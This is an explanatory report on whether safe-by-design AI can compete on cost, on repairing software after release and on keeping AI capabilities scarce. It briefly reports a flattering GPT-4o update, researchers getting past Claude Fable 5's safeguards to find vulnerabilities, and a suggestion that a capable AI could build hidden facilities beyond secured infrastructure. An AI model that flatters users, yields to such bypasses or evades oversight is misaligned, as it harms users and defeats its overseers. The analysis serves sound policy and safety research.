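
The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system. According to Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. Proving that the code met its specification took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof itself and 9 into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

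At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 27 minutes per line to design and write the code and 2.3 hours per line to prove it correct, or 4.1 hours including the tools. The proof raised total labour to between six and ten times that of the code alone. If effort grew in proportion to size, proving a 10-million-line program would take about 12,600 person-years. Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly, so the real figure could be higher.

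In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But engineers can specify precisely what seL4 should do, which is manage memory and pass messages between programs. They have no comparable description for a language model, which has billions of learned weights.

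AI is reducing the work needed to prove that programs meet their specifications. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27% in Lean, which requires more explicit reasoning. Those scores are already a year old. However, the tasks were short, and the models did not have to write the specifications.

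Proofs may also become possible for systems that engineers could never verify by hand. Ammann gives the example of a neural network that controls a power grid. Proving directly that the grid stays stable may be too difficult, but engineers can look for a certificate, a function that behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If the function falls at every step until the system comes to rest, the system must settle down. A neural network can learn such a function, and a small trusted program can check it.

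The same advances also make it cheaper to write software without proofs. Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line scientific toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Her programme exists because checking has not kept up with this output. Whether the relative cost of safety rises or falls therefore depends on whether AI improves faster at writing proofs than at writing code.

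Simpler safety measures are much cheaper. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that classifiers screening a hosted model's inputs and outputs added 23.7% to the compute needed to run it and made it refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. If chips cost $2 an hour, the classifiers add about 47 cents to the cost of each hour's work. A person who runs downloaded weights can leave them out and save that money.

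Proof could eventually cost less than testing for a company that builds many systems. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model but can reuse specifications and proof methods. Suppose, as an invented example, that developing the methods costs $100 million and applying them to one system costs $1 million. The safety cost is $101 million for the first system, but averages $2 million over a hundred systems. A later developer who gets the methods free pays only $1 million per system. That would greatly weaken the incentive to skip safety work, though skipping it would still save $1 million per system.

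### The safety cost falls on those who choose safety

When a rich developer pays for a safe design, the price of building an unsafe system doesn't go up, so anyone who skips the safety work still pays less. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unsafe system costs $10 million, an equally useful safe one costs $30 million, and both prices halve every year.

| Years | Unsafe system | Safe system | Extra cost of safety |
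|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| 4 | $625,000 | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| 6 | $156,000 | $469,000 | $313,000 |

The safe system always costs three times as much as the unsafe one. A $1 million budget covers the unsafe system after 3.3 years and the safe one after 4.9, so for about 19 months somebody with $1 million can afford to build only the unsafe system. The gap is the same length for any budget up to $10 million, but it starts at a different date for each.

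More generally, if safety multiplies the price by s and both prices fall by a factor of r each year, the safe system reaches a given budget later by:

ln(s) ÷ ln(r) years

If safety triples the price (s = 3), the delay is one year when prices fall threefold a year and less than five months when they fall sixteenfold. If safety multiplied the price by six, which is the lower figure for labour on seL4, the delay would be 2.6 years if prices halved each year.

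After the delay, builders can afford either system, but the unsafe one is still cheaper. A company could also spend the price of a safe system on an unsafe one with three times the training budget. A company that chooses safety may lose customers to competitors that do this. The extra cost in dollars shrinks over time, which makes safe systems easier to subsidise. In year four, a government could cover the difference for 100 builders with $125 million.

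The ratio between the two prices could change. If AI made proofs so cheap that the price of the safe system fell to a third each year while the price of the unsafe one halved, the two would meet after 2.7 years at about $1.5 million. A careless builder would then have no financial reason to choose the unsafe system. This is the best case for research into safe design, and it would deal with much of the problem, but a malicious builder would refuse the safe system even if it were free.

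Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate safe-by-design systems, acknowledge that solving the technical problem is insufficient if the solutions are not "globally implemented". Tegmark and Omohundro think provable safety would justify a very large expense, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world's annual output was about $105 trillion. But even if the expense is worthwhile for humanity as a whole, a single company may not be willing to pay it when its rivals don't.

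### Chips that refuse unproven code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose stopping malicious builders by enforcing the requirement in hardware. Chips powerful enough to run dangerous AI would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed safety standards. Governments would require all providers of such hardware to build this in. A person could still download or write an unsafe model, but would have no hardware that could run it.

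They would extend the rule to other machines that an attacker needs. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof of safety. If the group found other software, the data centre's chips would not run it. The DNA machine and the drones would also require proofs, so the group would have to get past all of these checks.

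Building checks into chips is the proponents' strongest reply to the safety-cost argument, because the checks would bind even people who don't want to be safe. This would shift the cost to chip companies and their honest customers, and a manufacturer that left the checks out could sell a cheaper or more convenient chip. Chip companies would therefore still have an incentive to cut corners, but far fewer companies make advanced chips than there are people who might misuse them.

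Chips that people already own are a larger gap. Omohundro acknowledged this in a 2024 exchange with the critic Andrew Dickson, noting that a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi. He would have preferred tight controls on chips but thought it was too late for them. A rule for new hardware would therefore take effect gradually, as old chips wore out or became too weak to run the models that mattered. It might still keep much larger future models from people who have only old hardware.

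### What a proof can cover

Dickson's main objection was that proofs apply to symbols, while the harm happens in the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that the computer's design contained no internal errors, but this did not show that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Eliminating every software fault would therefore cut a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

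Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argued that engineers would need to simulate a DNA sequence's effects on the human body to prove that it can't harm anyone. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating the body would also require accurate starting data, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

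Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't have to prove things about arbitrary systems. They can also sometimes know a system's limits without simulating it. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring has a constant total energy E, so if the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. Another participant doubted that anything this simple exists for a complex neural network.

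Omohundro proposed a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences carrying a regulator's digital signature, so the machine doesn't have to recognise every harmful sequence. Engineers would have to prove only that it rejects unsigned orders, which is a precise claim about a small piece of hardware and software. A committee of experts would still have to judge which sequences are safe. This is a good solution for that machine, and more convincing than the version in which the machine requires a proof that a virus is harmless.

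The same answer would change what a proof-checking chip does. Engineers could prove that a chip runs only licensed programs, stops after a certain date or works only in a certain place. Dalrymple and colleagues list time and location limits among the tasks that don't need complex specifications. But a chip that accepts any licensed program depends on the licensing authority to decide which AI is safe. A mathematical proof about the chip would leave open the hard question of how the AI will behave.

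A programmer in the exchange explained why that question is much harder. A developer can prove that a program will resist attack, because this concerns the program's own behaviour. To prove that the program will never damage anyone else's computer, the developer would need to know every flaw in every machine it might contact, including undiscovered ones, because even a series of normal requests might trigger one. The programmer thought the first kind of proof was feasible but knew of no technique for the second.

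Even a correct proof may not describe the machine someone is actually using. Dickson pointed out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a device has a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. An online customer has even less chance of knowing which system is answering. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, and trustworthy records of where each component came from. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper listed a working theory of such hardware among the unsolved problems.

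Omohundro himself gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack that works below the level of the software. A program reads the same memory cells over and over until the electrical disturbance changes neighbouring cells that the program has no permission to access. A proof about the software assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it wouldn't rule this out. Omohundro proposed modelling the electronics as well and proving that no permitted program can cause the fault. That extends the proof, but each additional layer adds to the cost and brings its own assumptions.

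The two also disagreed about how far such a proof can rely on physics. Omohundro argued that physicists have a complete theory of everyday conditions on Earth, so an attacker is unlikely to find a loophole in it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had worried that a proof might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. Goertzel's worry seems a smaller problem than the one Dickson raised. Even if the basic equations are right, nobody can use them to calculate how a person will respond to an AI's advice.

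Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling the world, at least until AI was already dangerous. His prediction about proofs has held up well since 2024, and ARIA's change of direction gives some support to his prediction about modelling. ARIA still hopes to model energy grids and medical devices, but it is starting with software, where engineers can describe the whole system exactly.

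### Making the targets harder to attack

Safe infrastructure would protect people even if the builders of unsafe AI didn't cooperate. Omohundro said in the exchange that this was his main aim. If a hospital's software has no exploitable flaws, an attacker gains little from a better tool for finding them, whether the attacker trained, rented or stole it. Omohundro also wants untrusted AI to do much of the work. It would write the replacement software along with a proof, and a simple, trusted checker would accept or reject the result.

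The hospital pays to protect itself, which gives it a reason to spend that a careless AI developer doesn't have. Suppliers can also spread the cost by selling the same verified component to thousands of customers. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, and a hypothetical $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $2.2 million, or $220 each for 10,000 customers.

Verified software won't stop a criminal who persuades an employee to hand over a password, unless the designers anticipated that in the specification. Safe-by-design systems also don't protect against a virus made on an old DNA synthesizer that runs no checks. And one participant in the exchange observed that a sufficiently capable AI could build its own hidden facilities, outside any infrastructure people had secured.

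Omohundro also thought that society would replace its insecure power-grid controllers, telephone systems and satellite networks only after large AI-powered attacks had begun, and that researchers should have detailed plans ready by then. Even then, a verified replacement would protect a hospital or power company only after someone there installed it.

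## What is known about keeping software updated after release

Developers routinely release software with faults they don't yet know about and repair it later. If this worked reliably for AI, a low-cost developer could release an unsafe model, learn from what went wrong and make it safe within weeks. A repair protects people only if six things happen in order:

1. Somebody finds the fault before it does serious harm.
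2. A fix exists.
3. The developer is still in business and willing to supply it.
4. The fix reaches the people who run the software.
5. They install it.
6. The old copies stop running.

Losses compound across the steps. If each of six steps succeeds for 95% of the copies that reach it, only about 74% of the copies end up repaired. Most of the field evidence is about installation, and it comes from ordinary software.

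### Finding a fault and fixing it

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A computer can check its connection to a server by sending a short message for the server to repeat. If an attacker overstated the message's length, the server would fill the gap with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. Released versions had contained the flaw for two years. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before the announcement. Attacks began less than 24 hours afterwards and came from almost 700 sources.

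An AI developer can miss a fault even when testers notice something odd. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was partly to blame. The user trial also relied on such ratings, so it was a poor way to detect flattery that users would rate highly.

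OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and saw the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was close to the best case for a repair, because one company ran every copy and had an older version that behaved better. A developer whose earlier versions all share the fault can't fix it by restoring one of them.

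The fix for Heartbleed, a single check that made the server discard requests with a false length, removed the flaw once installed. Developers usually can't fix a fault in a language model by correcting a line of code. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a newly trained classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against such techniques.

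If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That probably overstates the risk here, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. But the fix only makes the fault rarer, and other techniques may still work.

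### How quickly people install a repair

Durumeric and colleagues tracked the repair of Heartbleed by sending servers a harmless version of the false request and recording which ones answered. They scanned the million most popular websites and, every eight hours, a new random 1% of public internet addresses. They estimated that 24% to 55% of the popular sites with encrypted connections had been vulnerable at first. All of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix within 48 hours. Among the million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable then, and 3.1% were on June 4, almost two months after the announcement. Nearly all the improvement came in the first two weeks. The scanner missed roughly 7% to 10% of vulnerable servers, so the true shares were slightly higher.

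Ten networks, most of them owned by hosting companies, held over half of the vulnerable servers on the wider internet. When a few of these companies patched their servers in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day. The researchers also warned the operators of vulnerable servers in two waves, using the second group as a comparison, and found that a warning increased patching by 47%.

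After installing the fix, a server's operator also needed a new secret key and a new certificate, the file that proves a site's identity, because an attacker might already have copied the old key. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, about 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key. Fewer than 9% therefore replaced both, although 73% of vulnerable servers had received the software fix by then. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that even among sites with Extended Validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks, 67% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced weeks later. Updating an AI model would likewise not take back anything an attacker had obtained from the old version.

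The WannaCry attack of May 12, 2017 locked files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, and NHS Digital, which supported computer systems across England's health service, had sent alerts on March 17 and April 28. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the March patch covered.

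The hospitals had an obvious reason to protect themselves and had twice been told how. NHS Digital had also inspected cyber-security at 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it had no power to make them act. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Bigger trusts were infected more often, and some explained that mergers had left them running many versions of Windows. A properly managed firewall would have kept the attack out of even an unpatched network.

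### Log4Shell and the software inside other software

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. If an attacker typed a certain string into any field that a program recorded, Log4j could treat it as an instruction, fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Many companies did not know they had Log4j because it was inside components supplied by others. *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025) describes how they often had to wait for those suppliers to update first. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, released a first patch about two weeks after learning of the flaw, but had to strengthen it in later releases.

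*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of Java packages using Log4j moved to a repaired version within three months and 95% within a year. These percentages appear to cover only the 2,210 updates found among 10,650 packages, so they would show how quickly packages updated but leave out those that never did.

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counted all the affected libraries, including those that contained Log4j only through another library. The share that was still vulnerable fell to 65% in the first three months but took 308 days to reach 50%. If the early pace had continued, the share would have been about 23% by then. Libraries that used Log4j directly improved fastest, and those several steps removed lagged because any supplier in between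 could delay the fix. Fifteen months after the announcement, 392 of 973 public software projects that contained Log4j (40%) still had a vulnerable version.

That 40% overstates how many projects an attacker could have broken into, because the study counted every project that contained the vulnerable code, even if that code never ran. Log4Shell was not unusual, though. Of the Java vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 9% had disappeared from the latest version of every affected library.

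The evidence for later years is weaker. Sonatype, a company that sells tools for managing software components, reported that 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were of vulnerable versions. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* reports a share of 13% almost three years after the announcement, and Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports about 13% of nearly 300 million downloads in 2025. These figures suggest that improvement has stalled. But automated systems may download the same component many times a day, so the figures don't show what share of running systems is exposed.

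Attackers were still trying to exploit Log4Shell in October 2025, nearly four years after it was announced. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) recorded the attacks by monitoring 209 internet addresses in India that host no services, so any traffic arriving there was unsolicited. An attempt costs almost nothing, so this doesn't prove that many succeed.

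### Products that nobody repairs any more

When WannaCry struck, about 5% of the English health service's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of these copies were inside MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves, and health officials said the scanners' suppliers often gave poor support. Hospitals could disconnect the scanners from the network, but staff then had to transfer the results by hand.

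Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack, which suggests it could have repaired the old system earlier but did so only once the damage was public. A large company with a reputation to protect may release such a patch, but a company that has closed or moved on to other products will not.

Another problem is that outsiders often can't tell what software phones and connected devices are running. Heartbleed affected one version of Android, 4.1.1. Google estimated at the time that a third of Android devices ran some version of 4.1, but Durumeric and colleagues could not establish how many ran 4.1.1. They also identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras and a pizzeria's till. Some phones have since received longer support. Google promised seven years of updates for the Pixel 8, launched in 2023. A camera or scanner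 may stay in use for longer than that, and its owner may never think of it as a computer.

### Hosted models, published weights and models inside devices

Whether an AI developer can repair a model after release depends mostly on who runs the copies.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model inside a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write a repair | The developer | Anyone with the skill | Usually only the manufacturer |
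| Who has to install it | The host, once | Every holder of a copy | The owner, unless updates are automatic |
| Withdrawing the old version | The host switches it off | Impossible once people have copies | Possible only if the device obeys remote commands |
| If the developer closes | The service normally ends | Copies keep running | The device keeps running without repairs |

Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic disabled under the US government's order of June 2026, shows how fast a host can withdraw a model. Anthropic released it on June 9, and the order arrived on June 12, following Amazon's findings. The order gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026). It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. The company restored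 access on July 1 with the new classifier in place (Bove, 2026), and customers didn't have to install anything.

Anthropic acted under an order and thought the behaviour was borderline, so the case doesn't show that developers will withdraw a model on their own initiative. Anthropic also reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop others from doing what Amazon's researchers had done.

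The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version and hope that people switch. Many will if the new version is also more capable. But the old version stays in circulation, and it is hard to learn how many copies are in use. Durumeric and colleagues could measure the repair of Heartbleed because anyone can send requests to a public web server, but only the owner can send requests to a model on a private computer. Download counts, like Sonatype's figures, don't show how many copies are still in use.

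One advantage of open weights is that repairs don't depend on the original developer. If the company closes, a university or a rival can fine-tune the model and publish a safer version. This helps careful users, who would otherwise be left without fixes, like the hospitals with old scanners.

### Fifty thousand copies out of a million

If a million copies of a faulty model are in use and 95% of the holders install the fix, 50,000 faulty copies remain. A 95% rate would be excellent by the standards of Log4j.

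If the fault makes the model give bad financial advice that costs each holder $100 a year, the repair cuts the total annual loss by 95%, from $100 million to $5 million. The remaining cases may not justify much further effort.

Suppose the fault lets the model help design a weapon, and one hostile person with a faulty copy is enough for a disaster. The chance that at least one hostile person has a faulty copy depends on how rare such people are and whether they install the repair.

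| Share of holders who are hostile | Before the repair | After, if hostile holders update like everyone else | After, if hostile holders keep the old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 4.9% | 63% |

Someone who wants the dangerous help has every reason to refuse an update that removes it, so the last column is the realistic one. The repair achieves nothing against that person, even if all the honest holders install it. A 95% repair still helps a great deal if hostile holders are very rare and update without thinking about it.

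Patching can also reduce harm by more than the share of computers patched. Suppose that, without patches, each computer infected by a worm like WannaCry would infect ten others before somebody disconnected it. With 95% of computers patched, it infects only 0.5 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about two infections in total for each initial one. The unpatched 5% are then mostly safe too, because the other computers are patched.

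The faults behind Heartbleed, WannaCry and Log4Shell harmed the owners of the software. Those owners wanted the repair, or would have if they had understood the danger, yet many were slow to install it. Studies of patching therefore give an upper estimate of how many owners would install a repair that makes a model refuse requests they want to make.

### Whether AI helps attackers more than it helps repair

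Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) describes a race in which attackers try to reach systems before operators update them. Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that attackers can win this race cheaply with an open-weight model. Skilled people could already turn a published fix into an attack within a day when the flaw was as simple and famous as Heartbleed. With AI, less skilled people can afford to do this for many obscure flaws, which used to be safe partly because no attacker had bothered with them.

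AI can also speed up the writing of repairs, but that would have made little difference for Log4j. Apache took about two weeks to produce its first patch, and another 308 days passed before half of the affected libraries were fixed. If a model had written the patch in an hour, they would have reached that point about 4% sooner. Faster installation would save much more time, but companies delay updates because an update might break something that works.

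Zhang and colleagues built an automatic tool for this stage that did not use a language model. For each component, it looked for newer versions without the flaw, discarded those that would break the program and ran the program's own tests on the rest. It found a safe update to Log4j for 160 of 252 real projects. In a simulation that assumed every developer accepted its suggestions, it repaired 90% of 11,822 affected releases of Java libraries.

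The tool failed on 1,144 releases. In 42% of these, no repaired version was compatible with the program. A language model that can rewrite the program might fix many of them. In another 52%, a supplier had not yet published a safe version, often because hardly anyone maintained the component. AI could also do the maintenance, but someone has to be in charge of the component and willing to publish the result. WannaCry shows that better tools are not always enough, because a free patch already existed and the people responsible had received two warnings.

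Attackers benefit from AI as soon as they use it, but defenders benefit only when each organisation changes how it installs updates. Software that updates itself, such as most browsers, already gets fixes within days or weeks, and that delay could shrink further. AI will probably shorten the time it takes to attack a hospital scanner long before it shortens the time it takes to fix one.

### What European law requires

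The European Union has adopted two laws that make manufacturers responsible for parts of the update process. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and hardware that can connect to another device or a network. Manufacturers must repair security flaws free of charge for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Where it makes sense, products must install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. Since September 11, 2026, the adopted text has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start on December 11, 2027.

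The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update that was within its control, but generally not for an owner's failure to install one.

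Both laws exempt free and open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product becomes responsible for it. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets lighter duties, without fines, for organisations such as foundations that support open-source software used in business. The purpose is to avoid punishing volunteers, who might otherwise stop publishing code that others rely on.

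It is unclear which open-weight models are exempt. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model for free probably is, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service may well not be. A licence that restricts hosting businesses, like Kimi K3's, may not count as free and open-source. It is also unclear whether a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards counts as a security flaw under the Act. OpenAI's flattering update almost certainly did not, though someone who developed a diagnosed mental illness because of such a model might have a claim under the Directive.

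The Act excludes some products that have caused trouble, including medical devices such as MRI scanners, which come under separate rules. It also excludes most services that run entirely on a provider's servers, though this matters less because the provider can repair them centrally. Neither law can stop an old copy from running or make a hostile owner update it. Both laws address careless companies that sell in Europe, which are a large part of the problem with ordinary software but a smaller part with dangerous AI.

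### Whether a low-cost developer can pay for years of support

If supporting a model takes five engineers who each cost $200,000 a year (invented figures), five years of support costs $5 million, nearly as much as the computing for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. A million paying customers could cover this for $1 each per year. With 10,000 customers, each would have to pay $100 a year, which many would not pay.

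As training gets cheaper, support becomes more expensive relative to it. If the cost of matching DeepSeek-V3 falls by two-thirds each year, a developer who starts three years later would pay about $207,000 for computing. Engineers' salaries don't fall with the price of computing, so five years of support would cost 24 times as much as the training. Developers who enter the market because training has become cheap are therefore the least likely to have the money for support. AI may reduce the number of engineers they need, but they would still have to investigate reports, test repairs and take responsibility for the result.

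Some repairs also carry costs that a small developer might not foresee. After Heartbleed, the internet company CloudFlare cancelled all of its customers' certificates. It had hesitated because browsers would have to download a much longer list of cancelled certificates, and it estimated the cost of that extra traffic at about $400,000 a month.

How a developer earns money affects whether it keeps supporting its product. A company that sells subscriptions earns income for as long as people use the product, so it has a reason to keep it working. A company that sells a device once has already been paid, and may prefer that the customer buy a new one. A developer that gives weights away earns nothing from people who keep using an old version. A regulator could require developers to set aside money for support before release, so that support would continue if the company went bankrupt. That rule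 would bind companies the regulator can reach, and give anyone who publishes weights anonymously a further cost advantage.

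## Attempts to keep a technology scarce, and what they suggest for AI policy

Once a dangerous capability has spread, later fixes don't reach the people most likely to misuse it. Governments tried to keep some earlier technologies from spreading in the first place. Nuclear weapons and encryption are the examples people cite most often in arguments about AI, and the attempts to contain them had very different results.

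### Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts that at 0.4% of US GDP. More than 80% of the money went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

Keeping nuclear weapon designs secret turned out to be a weak barrier. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible, though the physicists still had no material to build it with.

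Governments therefore built their controls around the material. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Exporting countries coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that these controls have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation.

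The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The wider effort to limit their spread was more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, yet only nine have it today, and no terrorist group is known to have built one. Scarce material was only part of the reason. Allies under American protection had less need of a bomb, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Some countries also got around the scarcity, as a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

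Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, since both come from a few large, conspicuous plants. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner explains where she thinks the comparison fails by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

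Uranium enrichment has become cheaper. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the plants they replaced and are easier to hide. But a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Unlike a bomb, a trained model can also be copied. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) concluded after DeepSeek's success that nuclear-style verification was no longer enough, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own hardware.

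### Encryption

During the Cold War the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. By the early 1990s the government readily licensed only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all but too many for most others.

Cheaper computers undermined this arrangement. In 1995 a French researcher used spare time on academic machines to find a 40-bit key in about eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, although there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles an eavesdropper's work but adds almost none for the user, so by then an ordinary PC could use keys far too long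 for anyone to find by trying every possibility.

Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, appeared in 1991 and soon spread to other countries. The US government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. It also promoted a chip that would have let officials decrypt conversations, but hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000, it relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption.

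Kapoor and Narayanan credit court rulings and executive action with ending the export controls on encryption. Those did formally end the controls, but by then anybody abroad with a PC could already run strong encryption, so the controls mostly hurt American exporters. In 2015, fifteen years after the controls ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had required for exports, which put the sites' visitors at risk.

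The encryption case resembles published AI weights, which are also software that people can copy for free and run on fairly modest hardware. It is a poor guide to frontier training, which requires tens of thousands of chips, because writing PGP required nothing similar. The consequences of failed controls also differ. Strong encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it, whereas a model that helps someone design a pathogen would put other people at risk. The encryption case is therefore a reason to expect controls on copying to fail, but not evidence that the results would be good for AI.

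### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to slow China's military use of AI, so the controls were designed to keep a rival state from reaching the frontier of AI, not to stop a small group from running a model that already exists.

The rules have changed almost every year since. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model, to stay within the first limits, and the government barred its export in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, but the government changed course within months. It also withdrew a broader rule, which would have capped chip exports to much of the world, before companies had to comply. In January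 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20.

The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money, which suggests the controls had some effect. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking tasks. Even if the controls caused that whole gap, they had delayed China by months rather than many years. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as the difficulty of learning hacking skills from a rival model's answers.

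Smuggling weakens the controls further. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smuggled chips end up with many owners, so they may never form one large cluster. But 140,000 is seventy times the 2,000 chips that LeCun thought criminals could not hide.

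Hendrycks and colleagues propose making smuggling harder by licensing each chip sale and requiring owners to report every resale or relocation. More enforcement officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still there. Officials would also check that chips declared broken had been disposed of, so that nobody could resell them.

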